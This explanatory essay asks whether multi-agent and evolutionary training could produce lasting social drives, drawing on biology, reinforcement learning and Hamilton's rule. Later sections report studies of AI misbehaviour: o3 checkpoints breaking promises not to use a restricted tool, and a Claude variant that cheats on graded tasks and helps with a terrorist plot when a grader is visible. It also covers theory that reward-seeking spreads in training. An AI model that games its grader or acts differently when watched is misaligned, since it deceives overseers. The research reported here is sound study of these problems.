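# Could multi-agent training evolve social instincts the way natural selection did?

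## What social instincts are and what it would mean to evolve them in training

People feel affection for their children and friends, guilt when they let someone down, resentment at an unfair share, and a desire to retaliate against people who wrong them. Evolutionary biologists explain these feelings by the conditions our ancestors lived in. Our ancestors spent much of their time among relatives, met the same individuals repeatedly, had reputations to lose, and belonged to groups that competed with other groups. AI researchers can create conditions a little like these by training many agents together in a simulated world, and sometimes by copying the agents that do best. It is an open question whether such training could leave agents with lasting social drives, as natural selection did with people, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a drive.

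### Drives and behaviour

A social instinct is an innate drive that makes some ways of treating others rewarding or unpleasant in themselves. It differs from a habit, which an individual learns from experience, and from a strategy, which an individual follows because it expects to benefit.

Loneliness is a social instinct whose brain circuitry neuroscientists have partly identified. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated female mice from their cagemates for up to five days and measured how much contact they sought on reunion. Mice isolated for longer sought more contact, much as animals eat more after a longer fast. In the hypothalamus, which also regulates hunger and thirst, the team found neurons that fired during isolation and quietened when company returned. They then used light to switch these neurons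 on in mice that already had company. The mice sought contact anyway, and they avoided the chamber where the stimulation took place, so the state was unpleasant in itself, apart from any practical benefit of company. The six strains of mice also differed widely in how strongly they reacted to isolation, and selection needs inherited variation of this sort to act on.

Affection has a comparable basis. In mammals, birth and suckling release oxytocin, a hormone that triggers dopamine and the body's own opioids and helps mother and infant attach to each other. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes friendships and pair bonds as extensions of the same mechanism. People show a sense of fairness in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer.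 Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually reject low ones, according to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, a review of the biology of punishment.

Revenge is the clearest example of a drive that is separate from the benefit it evolved to provide. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013), in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, argue that it evolved as a deterrent, because someone who reliably hits back is a poor target. But people usually take revenge because they want to, not because they have worked out that a vengeful reputation will benefit them. On this account, the pleasure of revenge can't explain why revenge evolved, because the pleasure also needs an evolutionary explanation. The desire also extends beyond its deterrent purpose. Drivers retaliate against other drivers they will never meet again, and revenge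 is a causal factor in 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide. In one experiment that McCullough and colleagues review, players paid to punish others even though they changed groups after every round and so could not benefit if the people they punished behaved better afterward.

Brain scans loosely fit this picture. When players in an economic game planned to punish exploiters, scans showed activity in the striatum, an area that helps the brain learn which actions are worth repeating. Players with stronger activity there were willing to pay more to punish. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, another review, cautions that such activity is a sign of reinforcement and doesn't necessarily mean pleasure.

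A drive can be hard to tell from a well-learned strategy because drives also respond to circumstances. Victims retaliate more when an audience has seen the insult, as a calculating person would. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, discusses observations that suggest the wish to be liked or admired is an innate drive. Children crave admiration very early, in situations where he can see no benefit to them. Adults would be more pleased to learn that a film star secretly thinks well of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The craving also varies a great deal between people, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. One would expect such variation in an innate drive such as hunger, whereas almost everyone tends to pick up a useful learned strategy. These observations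 are inconclusive because they come mainly from everyday life. The mouse experiment is much better evidence because the researchers could turn the drive on directly.

### How artificial agents learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, here a program, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The reward function is the rule that sets this number at each moment. A designer usually writes it, for example giving one point for each apple collected and minus five for falling in the river. The agent's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

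The reward function is a closer counterpart of an animal's innate drives than the policy is. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes human drives as a reward function under which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things count one way or the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy but not its reward function. For agents to develop social instincts by living together, either something else has to change the reward function, or training has to produce something inside the policy that does the same job.

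In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each is part of the others' surroundings. If one agent learns to guard an apple tree, the environment changes for its co-players (the other agents in the game), and they have to adapt. In a common variant called self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself.

Population-based training adds selection. The system trains many agents in parallel, scores them at intervals, and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, slightly altering the copies' settings. Those settings may be technical, such as how fast an agent learns, but they can also include parts of the reward function. The population can then inherit, vary and lose drives in something like the biological sense. Fitness, the quantity that decides which variants get copied, is a score the designer picks, whereas in biology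 it is reproductive success, which nobody chose. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) goes further towards biology by giving each agent a genotype and modelling its rewards on evolutionary fitness.

### The problem that social drives solve

A simple game shows why cooperation needs explaining. Two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c = 1 and raises the other player's by b = 3. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row.

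| | The other helps | The other does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Do not help** | 3 | 0 |

Helping leaves you 1 worse off whatever the other player does. Yet two players who help get 2 each, and two who refuse get nothing. This is a social dilemma, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way.

In a large population where a fraction p of players help and players meet at random, a helper averages 3p − 1 and a non-helper averages 3p. The non-helper scores 1 more at every value of p, so agents that learn from their own payoffs drift towards refusing to help, and so does a population in which high scorers leave more copies. Eventually nobody helps and everyone scores 0, although everyone would score 2 if all of them helped.

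Helping can spread only if helpers receive help more often than non-helpers do. Suppose a helper's partner helps with probability p₁ and a non-helper's partner with probability p₂. The helper does better when 3p₁ − 1 > 3p₂, that is, when p₁ − p₂ > 1/3, which is c/b. Kinship, repeated meetings, reputation and competition between groups can each create such a gap, and biologists explain human social drives largely by describing how they do so.

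The same table can be used to show the difference between a drive to help and a strategy of helping. An agent whose reward is its own payoff plus w times the other player's gains 3w − 1 by helping, so it will help whenever w is above 1/3, even if the other player is a stranger it will never see again. A second agent values only its own payoff but has learned that its regular partner returns favours. Over a long series of meetings both agents help, and an observer counting helpful acts could not tell them apart. If they then meet only strangers, once each, and have time to adjust, the second agent stops helping while the first continues.

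An agent with the drive gets more reward from helping, but its payoff is still −1 when it keeps helping a stranger who refuses to help back. If agents are copied according to their payoffs, selection will remove the drive unless helpers receive enough help in return. Reward and fitness are separate quantities. With a social instinct, an individual's reward depends partly on what happens to others because, over many generations, this increased fitness.

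### Where the idea came from

Much of the current interest goes back to researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who were more interested in intelligence than in kindness. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, began with what they called the "problem problem", which is that an agent can become only as clever as its tasks require, and people have to build the tasks. They give the example of a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player has learned to line the edge with stones, there is nothing more to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go, which people have studied for millennia.

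In their view, other agents supply the tasks, in a sequence they named an autocurriculum. When one agent finds a better strategy, the best reply for the others changes, and their replies change the first agent's problem. Both cooperation and competition generate autocurricula. Villagers who overgraze a common pasture may solve the problem by punishing offenders, but punishing is a burden that each villager would rather leave to a neighbour, which creates a second social dilemma. In one algorithm they describe, sub-populations of agents grow in proportion to their success, so successful ones become crowded and face new competition.

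Leibo and colleagues themselves warned that an autocurriculum can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with agents relearning what earlier agents forgot. On whether the challenges would be diverse enough, they wrote "Perhaps not", and they credited human progress to our long cultural memory. They also described a loop more relevant to instincts, in which social pressure changes inherited dispositions. They suggest that groups in small societies punished violent members, often by killing them, and that over generations this made aggressive temperaments rarer and people more tolerant of non-relatives. How to set up such a loop in a computer was one of their open questions.

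Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues restated the argument in terms of data. They argued that learning systems were running short of new data, and that interacting agents could produce it by competing, forming lasting relationships, and merging into larger units, as cells once merged into bodies. They conceded that the multi-agent algorithms of the time did not achieve this and mostly settled into a fixed or repeating pattern.

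The argument supports the evolution of social instincts less than it may seem to. The endless new challenges need not favour cooperation. Relationships built on returned favours also reward cheating, then detecting cheats, then evading detection, and such an arms race would satisfy the theory. Leibo and colleagues also treat evolution and learning as two versions of one adaptive process, which is reasonable if the aim is skill but ignores the difference between changing a policy and changing a drive. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues themselves note that cooperating animals rely on bonding systems already built into them rather than working out social dilemmas from scratch.

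Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, came to the subject from a different concern, whether advanced AI will have anything like compassion or conscience. These might appear by default, if a capable learner among other minds needs only a few simple drives and builds the rest from experience. However, some competent people seem to lack some ordinary social drives, which counts against this. Alternatively, people may have to design them. Byrnes takes this view in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) and proposes adapting selected human drives for the reward function, while admitting that nobody yet knows what code to write. Evolving the drives is attractive because natural selection produced ours without anyone understanding how they work. Proposals range from simulating the conditions of human evolution to raising AI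 systems in simulated societies. But evolution produces whatever drives the environment favours, which may not be the ones designers want. In humans, it also produced envy and delight in a rival's suffering.

### What would count as success

A claim that training has "evolved social instincts" could refer to any of three achievements, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The most modest claim is that agents cooperate in the environment where they were trained, by helping one another, sharing a resource or punishing those that take too much. Researchers can establish this by counting how often agents do these things. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations in which some agents learned to police others that overused a common resource. Such a result shows that cooperation was rewarded under those rules, but not whether any agent would keep cooperating if it were no longer rewarded.

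To show a lasting drive to cooperate, an agent must also treat others well after the situation has changed, with unfamiliar partners and no prospect of return. The strictest test also lets the agent keep learning, so that it could drop the behaviour. An agent that fails at once may only have memorised how to deal with its old partners, while one that cooperates at first and then stops probably had a habit. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe existing methods for getting groups of artificial agents to cooperate as brittle in new situations.

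A social drive that evolves in training may not extend to humans. In most of this training the co-players are other artificial agents, so any concern for others that develops will be for those agents, and the payoffs don't require it to extend further. Human sympathy is also uneven in scope. Byrnes observes that it reliably includes family members and excludes bacteria, but that only some people care about the feelings of flies.

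## Where a social drive could be stored in an artificial agent

Agents can become hostile or cooperative towards one another even when their reward functions contain nothing social. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues showed this with two simple video games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They gave each agent its own neural network and rewarded it only for what it obtained itself. They then varied the rules and measured how the agents treated each other.

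In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. Apples grow back after a delay that the experimenters set. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Neither player gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Later changes in the rate of firing were almost always increases.

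In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures was bigger or the reward distance was longer. Some wolves found each other and then hunted together, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

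Larger neural networks, which gave the agents greater ability, made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this difference to which skills are harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards cooperated less in both games, and in Gathering this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

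This set-up could not produce a social instinct in the reward function. Learning changed the agents' policies, but the reward stayed at one point per apple, and no process copied the successful agents. An agent from a world with few apples fires because firing has brought it more apples. If apples became plentiful and it kept learning, it would have little reason to keep firing. Leibo and colleagues compare this kind of learning to habit formation in animals.

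### Selection and learning together

Changing the reward function requires a second training process around the first. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how two such processes fit together in nature, where evolution works slowly across generations and learning works quickly within a lifetime.

1. Each agent starts life with an inherited reward function and a starting policy.
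2. During its life, the agent learns to collect more reward. Its policy changes and its reward function does not.
3. The agent's fitness determines how many copies it leaves.
4. The copies inherit the reward function with small random changes, and each begins learning for itself.

A reward function spreads if agents that have it learn behaviour that raises their fitness. The agents need not know anything about fitness.

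David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early version in 1991. According to Abrantes and colleagues, each agent had an evaluation network, which rated its situation, and an action network, which chose what to do. Both were neural networks whose starting connections were set by evolution. During the agent's life, learning adjusted the action network to obtain better ratings, but the evaluation network did not change. An evolved liking for company, for example, would be stored in the evaluation network, so learning could not remove it.

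Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg later gave the idea a mathematical form. In the version that Abrantes and colleagues use, the best reward function is

R* = arg max over R of 𝔼[F(h, E)].

Here E is the environment, h is the series of policies an agent goes through as it learns to maximise R in that environment, and F is the resulting fitness. One tries every possible reward function, lets an agent learn under each, and keeps the one whose learners are fittest on average. The chosen reward function depends on how the agent learns, its environment, and what counts as fitness.

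Other agents complicate this because they are part of the environment and are also learning. Suppose selection has given some Gathering players a slight dislike of firing. The dislike does them little harm among peaceful players, but if aggressive players spread, those who have it will spend much of their time out of the game while others eat. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that an evolving reward function has no clear point to settle at when everyone else is also changing. A social drive can therefore evolve and later disappear even if the designer's rules stay the same.

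The method also takes a lot of computing. If each agent needed the 40 million steps that Leibo and colleagues used, a population of 50 evolving for 100 generations would need 200 billion. Abrantes and colleagues avoid the outer process by writing a reward that already matches fitness, defined as the survival and reproduction of the agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. This saves computing, but the drives no longer evolve. The designer has to know what the reward should be, and Abrantes and colleagues note that such a reward is possible only in a simulation. DeepMind researchers had already let selection shape part of the reward function, in two games called Cleanup and Harvest.

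Abrantes and colleagues are optimistic about the larger project because unrelated species often evolve similar solutions. Eyes, for example, evolved separately at least fifty times. The researchers believe that love, friendship and grief also evolved separately in elephants, dolphins, whales and people, in response to the problems of living with others, and that artificial agents might develop something similar if they faced those problems. But these animals are weaker evidence than eyes, because they are all mammals that nurse their young. Their ancestors already had a bonding system for evolution to extend, whereas an artificial agent starts without one.

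### When a drive is better than knowing the goal

The ideal reward function for an agent with unlimited experience and foresight would be fitness itself. Real learners have limited experience and foresight, so selection can favour rewarding them for something other than fitness.

One reason for a drive to be inborn is that some dangers kill an animal before it can learn to avoid them. Suppose a hollow full of berries hides a predator that kills the visiting animal on 2 percent of visits. An animal rewarded only for eating will learn to love the hollow, because it gets berries on every visit it survives. After 50 visits, only 36 percent of such animals are still alive. An animal born with a dislike of dark hollows eats less but lives longer. Selection can produce that dislike because it acts on thousands of deaths, whereas no individual can learn from its own. Steven Byrnes makes this argument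 about habitats in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. He reasons that in most animals some sights and smells must be pleasant from birth, since the penalty for living in the wrong place is rare and often fatal.

A learner can also undervalue social benefits that arrive late. In the game of helping described earlier, a favour takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient. Suppose the recipient reliably returns it. The agents of Leibo and colleagues discounted future rewards by 1 percent a step, so 3 points arriving T steps later are worth 3 × 0.99ᵀ now. Once T passes about 110, that is less than 1, and the agent learns not to help. Yet a game lasts 1,000 steps, and each exchange would have added 2 points to the agent's total. If selection is based on total points, a variant with a drive to help will do better than one rewarded only by its own score, because the drive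 offsets the discounting.

By the same reasoning, a drive will not evolve if agents can learn for themselves that helping benefits them, because an inborn pleasure in helping would then add little to their fitness and make them easier to exploit. Simulated agents can often learn this, since they can play millions of rounds and their mistakes rarely do lasting harm. A player removed in Gathering comes back and can learn from the experience, unlike an animal killed by a predator. Training that makes learning easy may therefore weaken the pressure to evolve drives.

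Even for humans, it is disputed how much of the social drive evolution has to supply. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* includes replies from Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, arguing that children have no innate drive for status. He proposes that infants are born wanting to control their surroundings and keep their options open. They soon find that their parents' thoughts and moods affect what happens to them, so they try to influence those too. Byrnes replies that an infant cannot work out which actions will bring it allies and options years later, so evolution must have supplied more specific rewards. If Cannell is right, multi-agent training could produce status-seeking with no social reward at all. But it would be a learned strategy, and an agent would have no reason to keep it in a world where other agents' opinions made no difference.

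### Pointing a drive at its object

Even if selection favoured a drive to be liked, something would still have to detect when another individual likes you. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics hurts because it implies that she thinks you are stupid. Your ideas of Rita, of politics and of what people imply by their remarks all formed during your life, in brain cells whose roles nobody could have predicted at your birth, so your genes can't contain an instruction to feel hurt when those particular cells fire. Byrnes treats this as the main puzzle about how social instincts work.

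A more radical version of the argument holds that genes cannot directly specify a reaction to any learned concept, such as being cheated, having low status or thinking about one's family. They can specify reactions to raw sensations, because the nerves from the eye or the skin are in predictable places. Genes might also be able to locate the concept of a person if it formed in roughly the same part of everyone's brain, but people blind from birth develop a very different layout and still care about other people. On this view, most human values come from simple rewards combined with a great deal of learning. A partial answer is that animals regulated hunger and mating long before they had large brains, so later brain regions could attach their concepts to bodily signals that already existed. This helps explain hunger and lust better than it explains a sense of fairness.

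Cannell's solution, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching, starts with a crude innate detector in an old part of the brain for something important, such as the human figure. A newer part later learns a much better concept of the same thing. Because the two tend to be active at the same time, the brain can connect them, and the learned concept takes over the detector's role. Byrnes thinks this is largely correct, and points to evidence that people have an innate face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and that mice have a bird detector that responds to a dark patch growing in the upper part of their view.

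Newly hatched geese show how a crude detector can work well and still fail. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and follows it from then on. In the mechanism that Byrnes sketches, a simple visual detector trains a more precise one during those hours, and then the training stops permanently. The simple detector works because the conspicuous object near a nest is nearly always the mother. It can fail in other surroundings, and goslings have also fixed on boots and boxes.

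Detecting another individual's feelings is harder, since feelings have no fixed appearance. Byrnes suggests that the brain gets some of this information as a side effect of learning to predict its own reactions. Your brain learns to predict a cringe when someone punches you in the stomach. Seeing someone else take the punch activates some of the same concepts, so it produces a weak cringe as well. He calls this brief reaction a transient empathetic simulation. The older brain regions can respond to it without any understanding of the other person. Circuits there can produce compassion by turning the other person's distress into displeasure, or delight at a rival's suffering by turning it into pleasure. He offers these mechanisms as informed guesses, and much of his support for this one comes from introspection and from his inability to think of an alternative.

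Simple simulations largely avoid this problem. In the game Gathering, each player sees itself in blue and its opponent in red, so a reward function could respond to other players by responding to red. A designer can even feed one agent's score directly into another's reward. These shortcuts make social drives much easier to evolve in a simulation than in an animal, but a drive tied to red squares or to a score supplied by the software would have nothing to respond to in an environment without them. Lasting concern for others would need a detector that still works when their appearance changes.

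### Copying human drives

For a future AI that learns as the brain does, Byrnes would rather copy selected human drives than repeat the process that produced them. He expects such an AI to behave like a ruthless sociopath if it lacks those drives. He and Cannell agree that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of code, which is long for a reward function but short for a computer program. Byrnes thinks only part of that code would concern kindness.

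His 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* groups the most important social rewards into four:

| Reward | What is rewarding | Include in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | A friend feels good | Yes |
| Approval | A friend thinks well of you | Yes |
| Schadenfreude | An enemy suffers | No |
| Provocation | An enemy is upset with you | No |

Someone who copies drives can leave out the bottom two rows, but someone who evolves them doesn't have that choice, because the same competition that rewards loyalty to friends can also reward hostility to enemies.

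Sympathy alone would also be dangerous in a very powerful system, because the simplest way to make people feel good might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this, since in people it leads to pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect for what others want, even when nobody is watching.

He is unsure whether this would work and argues both sides. He argues pessimistically that approval keeps people honest partly because they might get caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. A system powerful enough never to be found out might lose that restraint, or might brainwash people into admiring it. He argues optimistically that people also act to please characters who do not exist, or to live up to an image of themselves, and that they don't try to manipulate a cartoon character into liking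 them. He also gives the pessimist's reply, that people who lose social contact or gain unchecked power often do start behaving in strange or harmful ways.

This objection applies equally to evolved drives. Human drives evolved among individuals of roughly equal power, who could retaliate or withdraw their help. Training many equal agents together would recreate those conditions, and the resulting drives might depend on them. With copying, people can at least inspect and change the reward function they wrote.

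### A drive inside the trained policy

A drive could be stored in an agent's policy as well as in its reward function. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Its policy contained a goal that was not in its reward function. Training might similarly give a policy a disposition to be kind, even if kindness is not part of the reward function.

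For most language models, the policy is the store that matters, because developers normally switch off the reward function before release and the policy then acts without it. An animal's drives, in contrast, keep rewarding and punishing it throughout life. If a dog becomes less friendly, it can relearn friendliness because it still finds company pleasant. A disposition that exists only in the policy isn't reinforced in this way, so later training under different rewards can gradually erase it. Policies do have an advantage over genes, since a designer can copy everything an agent has learned into the next generation.

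Researchers have begun to describe changes in a policy with equations from evolutionary biology. The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads, has a simple form when offspring resemble their parents exactly:

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is reproductive success and w̄ is its average. Suppose an agent is considerate in half of its attempts at a task, considerate attempts score 0.6 on average and the rest 0.4, and training reinforces attempts in proportion to their scores. The covariance is 0.05 and the average score is 0.5, so the share of considerate attempts rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent, even if the scoring rule does not include consideration.

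*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea, first on a simple artificial policy and then on small language models. With the simple policy, the reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and the researchers varied how strongly an irrelevant trait correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that the policy never displayed could not change. Kindness could spread this way without being rewarded directly, but only if the policy is already kind sometimes and its kind attempts tend to score well.

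How common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning matters in larger models too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines this starting frequency with how much advantage the reward gives the behaviour. The combination predicted what happened to behaviours better than starting frequency alone, and the developers used such predictions to suppress undesired habits, such as unnecessary formatting. Language models start closer to considerate behaviour than the agents in Gathering do, because they first learn from human writing, which contains many examples of it. Reinforcement learning can then make that behaviour more or less common.

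Whether kind attempts score well depends on who scores them. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts environments in which people judge an agent's actions with ones in which a program checks only whether the agent finished the task. The program rewards finishing even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Consideration for others then adds nothing to the score, and training will tend to remove it if it slows the agent down.

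### Concern for others or pursuit of reward

An agent could also learn to pursue whatever earns reward from its grader, the process that scores its work. Such an agent treats others well only while it expects that to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to detect this. They trained two copies of a language model on separate sets of invented documents about what its grader wanted. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two. A model that cares about its score should then behave in the opposite way to one that cares about the leadership's wishes.

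The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

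The 9 percent figure is as informative as the 87 percent figure. An observer who saw only the second copy would have thought it trustworthy, but most of its honesty depended on what it expected would score well. Any drive the late version had to keep promises for their own sake was weak.

Further checks support the method. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes models that the team deliberately trained to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward also followed the grader much more than the unmodified version did. However, the trend over o3's training was stronger in some tests than in others, and the method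 cannot show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that a pattern of thinking spreads in training if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and that how common the pattern is at the start also matters. If an agent trains in 100 environments that each have a different good strategy, training reinforces each strategy in only one environment, but it can reinforce in all 100 the habit of working out what scores well. Concern for others would have the same advantage only if it improved scores in most of the environments.

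Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, turns this kind of argument into a mathematical framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including the pursuit of reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare. Training agents with many partners in many games should therefore weaken habits that suit only one partner, but it may replace them with a talent for finding out what each game rewards instead of with kindness. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several closely related motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

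Training can also reward concern for others directly, with more encouraging results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being, and these examples made up a small share of the training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health questions alone also improved results on deception and cheating. Harmful further training eroded the new traits less easily than the researchers' comparison model would suggest. That resistance is better evidence of a lasting disposition than the benchmark scores, because a model can also do well on benchmarks by pursuing a high score.

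A policy may also contain different dispositions for different situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model then cheated enthusiastically on other graded tasks. It still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, and it did no worse than the standard model on ethics tests unrelated to grading. But it would help with such requests if the researchers told it that a grader was scoring the result and made the grader visible. The model had kept its ordinary ethics through the training, but whether it acted on them depended on whether the situation looked like a test.

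## Kin selection: helping agents that share the same genes or weights

Animals that help their relatives can receive more help than those that don't, because relatives tend to inherit the same dispositions. An animal with a gene for helping probably has siblings with the gene too, so the family members help one another. Families without the gene don't get this help.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out when such a gene will spread. Under what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, helping evolves when

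rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness.

The rule follows from counting copies of the helping gene. Suppose an act of helping leaves the helper with c fewer offspring and the recipient with b more. A fraction r of the recipient's genes are copies of the helper's, inherited from the same ancestors, so on average the act removes c copies of the helping gene and adds rb. The rest of the recipient's genes are a random sample of the population's, so extra copies of them enlarge the population without changing the helping gene's frequency.

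Relatedness is 1 for clones, 1/2 for siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. In Hamilton's model, an animal would therefore give its life to save more than two brothers or more than eight cousins, but never to save only one other individual. The same rule limits how much relatives take from each other. An animal will deprive a sibling of food if it can use at least half of what it takes, or a half-sibling if it can use at least a quarter. Kin selection therefore favours relatives and gives strangers no protection.

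For helping to spread in the game described earlier, a helper's partner had to be more likely to help than a non-helper's partner, by a margin of more than c/b. Relatedness, r, provides that margin when it is greater than c/b. If a fraction p of the population helps, a helper's partner helps with probability r + (1 − r)p and a non-helper's partner with probability (1 − r)p, so the difference is r.

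The rule also follows from the Price equation, as *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* shows. If an individual loses c by helping and gains b when its partner helps, then in one generation

change in the share of helpers = (rb − c) × V / w̄

where V is the variance in helping between individuals and w̄ is average fitness. Suppose half the population helps, so that V = 0.25, and everyone has a baseline fitness of 10. Average fitness is then 11. Among siblings the share of helpers rises from 50 to about 51 percent in a generation, and among strangers it falls to about 48 percent.

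### Relatedness between networks

In a simulation, the genes can be any settings that successful agents pass on, such as the connection weights of a neural network or a number in the reward function. Relatedness is then the degree to which partners are more alike than chance in the settings that affect helping. A common formula, which appears in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, is

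r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that two partners carry the same version of a gene, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population.

The comparison with the population matters a great deal in training. Suppose a designer replaces most of a population with slightly altered copies of the best agent. The agents are now all similar, but if partners meet at random, Q equals Q̄ and relatedness is zero, so a helper's partner is no more likely to help than any other agent's partner. For kin selection to work, the population needs several distinct lineages, and agents have to meet members of their own lineage more often than they would by chance.

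Measuring similarity across a whole network can also mislead, because most of the weights in a large network may have nothing to do with helping, and two networks with very different weights can behave identically. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) says that biologists sometimes avoid this problem by calculating relatedness from how well one individual's social behaviour predicts its partner's. The paper's own experiment used clones, which was a simpler way to avoid it.

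### Robots that evolved to share

Waibel and colleagues simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena half a metre square. Each group had to find eight pieces of food and push them to a white wall. A neural network with 33 connection weights controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept or shared the credit for food it delivered. A robot scored c points if it kept the credit. If it shared, it scored nothing and the other seven split b points.

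The 33 weights were the robot's genes and began as random numbers. In each generation, 1,600 robots foraged in 200 groups, and a robot's chance of passing on its weights was proportional to its score. The score included no bonus for helping relatives. Mutation altered some of the copied weights, and the process ran for 500 generations.

The researchers controlled relatedness by choosing which robots were in each group. Groups of eight unrelated robots had a relatedness of 0, groups of eight clones had a relatedness of 1, and mixed groups, such as seven clones and one outsider, fell in between. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations for each of the 25 combinations.

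The results matched Hamilton's rule in every combination. Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. When the cost was only 1 percent of the benefit, robots with a relatedness of 0.25 shared nearly all their food, but unrelated robots still shared almost none. When r equalled c/b, selection should have neither favored nor opposed sharing. Robots in these populations shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start. The populations also differed from one another far more than in the other treatments, as expected if only chance was changing them.

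The experiment tested only five levels of relatedness, so it couldn't locate the switch to altruism very precisely. But the match is still impressive, because Hamilton had assumed slow selection and these robots often changed abruptly. In more than 40 percent of the cases that Waibel and colleagues tested, a single mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter.

The match depends partly on how the researchers set the benefits. Each shared item was worth the same however many others the group shared, so the benefits simply added together. Biologists agree that Hamilton's rule works in that case but disagree about its scope when benefits combine in other ways, according to *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025). In Wolfpack, for example, one wolf's contribution to a capture depends on whether the other wolf is close.

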